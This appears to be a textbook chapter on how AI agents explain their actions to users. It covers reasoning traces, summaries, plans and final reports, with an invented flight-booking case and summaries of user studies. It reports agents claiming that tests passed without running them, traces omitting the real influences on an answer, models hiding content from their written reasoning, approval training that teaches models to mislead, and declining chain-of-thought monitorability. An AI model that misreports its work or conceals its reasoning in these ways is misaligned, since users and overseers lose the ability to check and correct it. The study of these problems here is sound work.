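If two true explanations lead to equally good decisions, designers should give users the one they prefer. Haag's results suggest that this situation may be common. To check whether two explanations work equally well, designers have to test them on cases where the AI is wrong, because the food assistant's two kinds of explanation looked equally good until the assistant made a mistake.

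## Language-model agents: showing users the model's reasoning

The food assistant only gave advice, but many AI systems now act on people's behalf. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions, such as opening a web page, filling in a form or making a payment. Unlike the coffee agent, it has no explicit plan that a program could use to find its reasons. A language model writes most explanations of what the agent did, and these can be clear and convincing without being faithful to how the agent chose its actions.

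### What a user may see

An agent's screen can show five kinds of record:

- A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it answers or acts. Whatever the model has already written can influence what it writes next.
- A *summary* is a shorter version of the trace. The same model or another one writes it.
- A *plan* lists the steps the agent expects to take. The model writes it before starting, and the agent may later depart from it.
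- An *action log* lists what the agent did. The software around the model records each action as it happens, so this is the only one of the five that no language model writes.
- An *answer to "why did you do that?"* is new text that the model writes after the event, based on whatever parts of the earlier record it receives.

Companies differ in how much of the trace they show. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said users would see a model-written summary instead of the trace itself. It cited user experience, competition and its wish to monitor the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what appear to be summaries, while DeepSeek R1 gives access to the full trace.

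Designers may also have less reasoning to show users. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that the company did not intend this.

### An agent that books the wrong flight

In this invented example, Lena asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Berlin to Lisbon on Friday that arrives before 6 pm. She has a suitcase to check in. Two flights arrive in time. The morning flight costs €120 including a suitcase, and the afternoon flight costs €95 plus €60 for a suitcase. The agent books the afternoon flight, so Lena will pay €155 in total, €35 more than she needed to.

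She could see any of these explanations:

- the trace: "Two flights arrive before 6 pm. The morning one is €120 and the afternoon one is €95. The user has a suitcase. The afternoon page mentions bags, so a suitcase is probably included. The afternoon flight is cheaper. Book it."
- a summary that gives a goal and a belief: "I wanted the cheapest flight that would take your suitcase, and I thought the afternoon fare included one."
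- a contrastive answer to "why not the morning flight?": "The afternoon flight was €25 cheaper."

Lena can find the mistake fastest from the summary, because she can check the belief on the airline's website. Only the trace shows that the agent was guessing, which might make her wonder what else it guessed. But a real trace could run to several pages, with "probably included" somewhere in the middle.

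The contrastive answer lets her compare the two prices, but she will find the mistake only if she remembers the suitcase. Like the pancake robot's contrastive explanations, it also hides any fault that both options share, such as a search for the wrong Friday.

None of the three explanations shows whether the price was the real reason. If the booking site had labelled the afternoon flight "recommended", and the agent tends to book whatever has that label, the model could still have written all three. The action log would show that the agent never opened the page of baggage fees, but not why it picked the flight. To find out whether the label affected the choice, someone would have to move it to the morning flight and run the search again.

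### Do traces help people catch wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on people who couldn't easily check an AI's answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each eight problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The AI had answered half the problems wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

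The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the AI's answers. Each of the others also saw either the full trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation arguing both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found it helpful for understanding the AI |
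|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | not asked |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument a little better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points.

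The arguments for and against helped people spot wrong answers the most, but the evidence is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point gap. The idea deserves a larger test because it is easy to try. For example, Lena's agent could add, "This may be the wrong choice if the fare doesn't include a suitcase."

The last column contains the clearest warning for designers. People were most likely to say that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model wrote it afterwards. They were least likely to say this about the trace, the only text the answering model produced while working towards its answer.

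People also judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful (56 per cent correct) than when they called it unhelpful (67 per cent). They had accepted 87 per cent of the answers whose traces they called helpful, compared with 36 per cent of the others. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful simply because they had already decided to believe the answer.

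Another small study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations improved accuracy by 29 per cent and confidence by 25 per cent. If the model was usually right, though, people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

Giving users evidence they can check may help more than giving them a longer argument. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A link to the airline's baggage fees would take Lena straight to the information the agent got wrong.

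### People like plans, but plans can hide errors

The layout of a model's reasoning can matter as much as its content. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts with 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems in each layout, and the researchers kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six. They then planted a single error in some of the versions and asked participants to find it.

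| Layout | Named as favourite | Located the planted error | Saw an error where there was none | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
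| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Plans were the most popular layout, but people located only 57 per cent of the errors in them, compared with 95.5 per cent in plain step-by-step text. Plans led in popularity by only two people out of 50 (13 to 11, or 26 to 22 per cent). The gap in locating errors is much larger, although most of these percentages seem to come from only 20 to 25 judgements each.

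The false-alarm rates call for even more caution, because with so few judgements the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 per cent could be as small as two people against five. Lim and colleagues point out that the layout participants most often named as best for locating errors, the series of smaller problems, also produced the most false alarms. The participants' choice was still reasonable, because they located 90.5 per cent of the errors in that layout.

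A sensible plan may hide errors because it makes the steps the agent takes to carry it out look sensible too. Lena would probably approve of "find flights, compare prices including baggage, book the cheapest", even though the agent made a mistake when it compared the prices.

### Checking an agent that browses the web

Checking an agent that has clicked through dozens of pages is harder than judging a finished piece of reasoning. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work, with 12 participants in each. The participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and knew about agents, so ordinary users would probably find the task at least as hard.

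In the first study, participants used an agent that displayed its plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

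The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. They made the displays by hand:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main steps
- a short text with *citations* that opened the relevant screenshots
- a *specification*, which listed what the answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with citations and 65 per cent with the specification. Those who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. On average, participants also ranked the specification highest and the flowchart lowest, so here their preferences matched their performance. But participants used each display on different tasks, and checking with the specification took the longest, at about nine minutes per task.

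The specification would suit Lena well because it would list "the afternoon fare includes a suitcase" under "assumptions", so she wouldn't have to think to ask about it.

In the third study, people found errors faster with a new display based on the specification than with the original screen, but they judged the answer correctly about as often. When they missed an error, those using the new display were more confident that the agent was right, a large effect (0.85 standard deviations).

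People also have trouble reading an explanation while the agent works. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) struggled to follow the web page and the agent's reasoning at the same time, and most relied mainly on the reasoning. Someone who does this can miss mistakes that appear only on the page. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, many people wanted to do something else while the agent ran and return when it had finished. Several then focused on the final result or looked further only if something seemed wrong.

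### What the agent's final report leaves out

A user who returns when the agent has finished usually finds a report that the agent wrote about its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the action logs of real programming sessions. The users were software developers, but an AI agent that books travel would produce its report in the same way.

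A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in 11. Users don't want a list of all 59 actions, but a report has to leave out the right ones. Some reports also included results that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. In Lena's case, the equivalent would be a report that said "I checked that your suitcase is included" when the agent had not checked.

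The researchers also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more, relative to what it had done, the further it had departed from that plan. They scored each report like this:

```
score = share of the report that matches the plan
        − share of the report that matches the log
```

A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Scores rose with the distance between plan and log (correlation 0.55), which suggests that agents underreport their changes of plan. However, part of this correlation comes from how the score is defined, because a score can be positive only if the agent departed from its plan. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The median score across all sessions was zero.

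### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace mentions what influenced an answer by planting the influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to another answer, such as "A professor I know thinks it's C."
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer.
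4. Read the trace to see whether it mentions the hint.

The result is the share of changed answers for which the trace admits the influence:

```
faithfulness = answers that switched to the hint and whose trace mentions it
               ÷ answers that switched to the hint
```

If 40 answers out of 100 switched and the traces for ten of those mentioned the hint, the score would be 25 per cent. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers have to allow for the few answers that would have changed without the hint.

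Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the figures don't show how newer ones would score.

The test covers only influences that someone thought to plant. A model whose trace reliably mentions a professor's opinion might still leave out a "recommended" label on a booking site. A trace can omit an influence without containing anything false. Lena's agent could correctly write that the afternoon flight had the lower fare but leave out that it stopped looking once it saw the label.

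Readers can't do this test by eye. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as faithful ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from two qualities that readers can judge more easily. *Legibility* means that a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* means that the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer.

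### Hard problems with no visible reasoning

Coverage is likely to get worse as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. It reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

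One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how AISI tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI tested solved only those that would take about six minutes.

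Comparing two air fares takes a person about a minute. A model that can solve, without writing anything down, a problem that takes a person 40 minutes could easily choose Lena's flight that way too. Its trace might then be a few sentences that had little effect on its choice, and Lena would learn no more from a faithful summary of them.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better at this than earlier ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. Still, when a reason is missing from the written reasoning, users can now be less confident that it played no part in what the model did.

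In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for the causes. Models first learn to predict text, in a stage of training called pretraining. The researchers found that models that predicted text better after this stage could reason better without writing. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Later stages of training could make models better at controlling what their traces contain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models become more intelligent.

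Designers therefore can't solve the problem by improving the display. Better pretraining is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, so the agents people most want to use may also be the ones whose traces cover the least of their reasoning.

Asking the agent afterwards isn't a dependable substitute. AISI questioned models after tests in which they had tried to cheat. Even when the models acknowledged what they had done, they often described it as allowed. AISI notes that the models may sometimes have misunderstood what was allowed. If Lena asks whether the agent followed her instructions, it may wrongly say yes, even if it is sincere.

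### Rewarding explanations that people approve of

Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of explanations that sound clear and confident, this training will reward those qualities whether or not the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

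In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on approval and then asked people with limited time to check the models' work. People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming tasks. The experiment tested answers and the arguments for them, not an agent's explanations of its actions, but the same incentive applies to both.

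Palod and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains why people found the one-sided arguments so helpful. They can't confirm this because they didn't compare models with and without the training. But a company that trained its agent on their participants' helpfulness ratings would have chosen the one-sided argument over the other explanations, and people accepted the most wrong answers when they saw that argument.

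Training the final answer to please people could change the trace as well, even if the trace is left out of the training, because the same model usually writes both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, raises this possibility and calls for more research on how training affects traces.

When developers know which bookings are right, they have a better target. They could show test users a mix of right and wrong bookings and reward explanations that help people tell which are which. The for-and-against explanation might do well in this test, and "The afternoon flight was €25 cheaper" would do badly.

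### One record for auditors, another for users

In 2024, OpenAI decided to hide its model's reasoning trace from users. It argued that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely, so it did not want to train the trace to suit users' preferences or its own policies. It also did not want to show users a trace without that training. Competition was another of its reasons, but the argument about monitoring still holds. A company that shows customers the trace has an incentive to make it short, tactful and reassuring, and each of these changes could remove something an auditor needs.

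Auditors and users also ask different questions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three tasks for overseers: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. An investigator who wants to know why an agent keeps misreading baggage rules needs the full trace, the log and the pages the agent saw for hundreds of bookings. Lena needs an explanation of one or two sentences and a way to change her flight.

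Separation prevents users from finding a phrase like "probably included" for themselves, and makes them rely on a text that its author may have optimised to please them. It also leaves the company holding all the evidence. If Lena wants her €35 back, she needs more than the explanation written for her, so she should be able to request the record of her own booking.

A short explanation for users can still depend on the auditors' record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing the plan, the log and the report separately, and marking any claimed result that no action in the log confirms. If Lena's agent reported that it had checked the baggage allowance, but the log showed no visit to the baggage page, the software would add a warning. This check doesn't require any language model's account to be accurate, because the software around the model produces the log. The warning would catch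 false claims about what the agent did, but not about why it did it.

Users could open more of the record when they want it. In *ReUseIt* (2025), people who used web agents asked for this kind of layered explanation. Lena's first layer could show the goal and the belief, the second the agent's assumptions with links to the airline's pages, and the third the action log.

A developer could also have a separate model write the user's explanation from the trace and the log, so that training on approval would not reward the agent's model for writing a more pleasing trace. The second model would need a faithfulness test too, but this is easier to run than a test of the agent's hidden reasoning. Testers could change one fact in the trace and the log, such as whether the agent opened the baggage page, and see whether the explanation changes with it.
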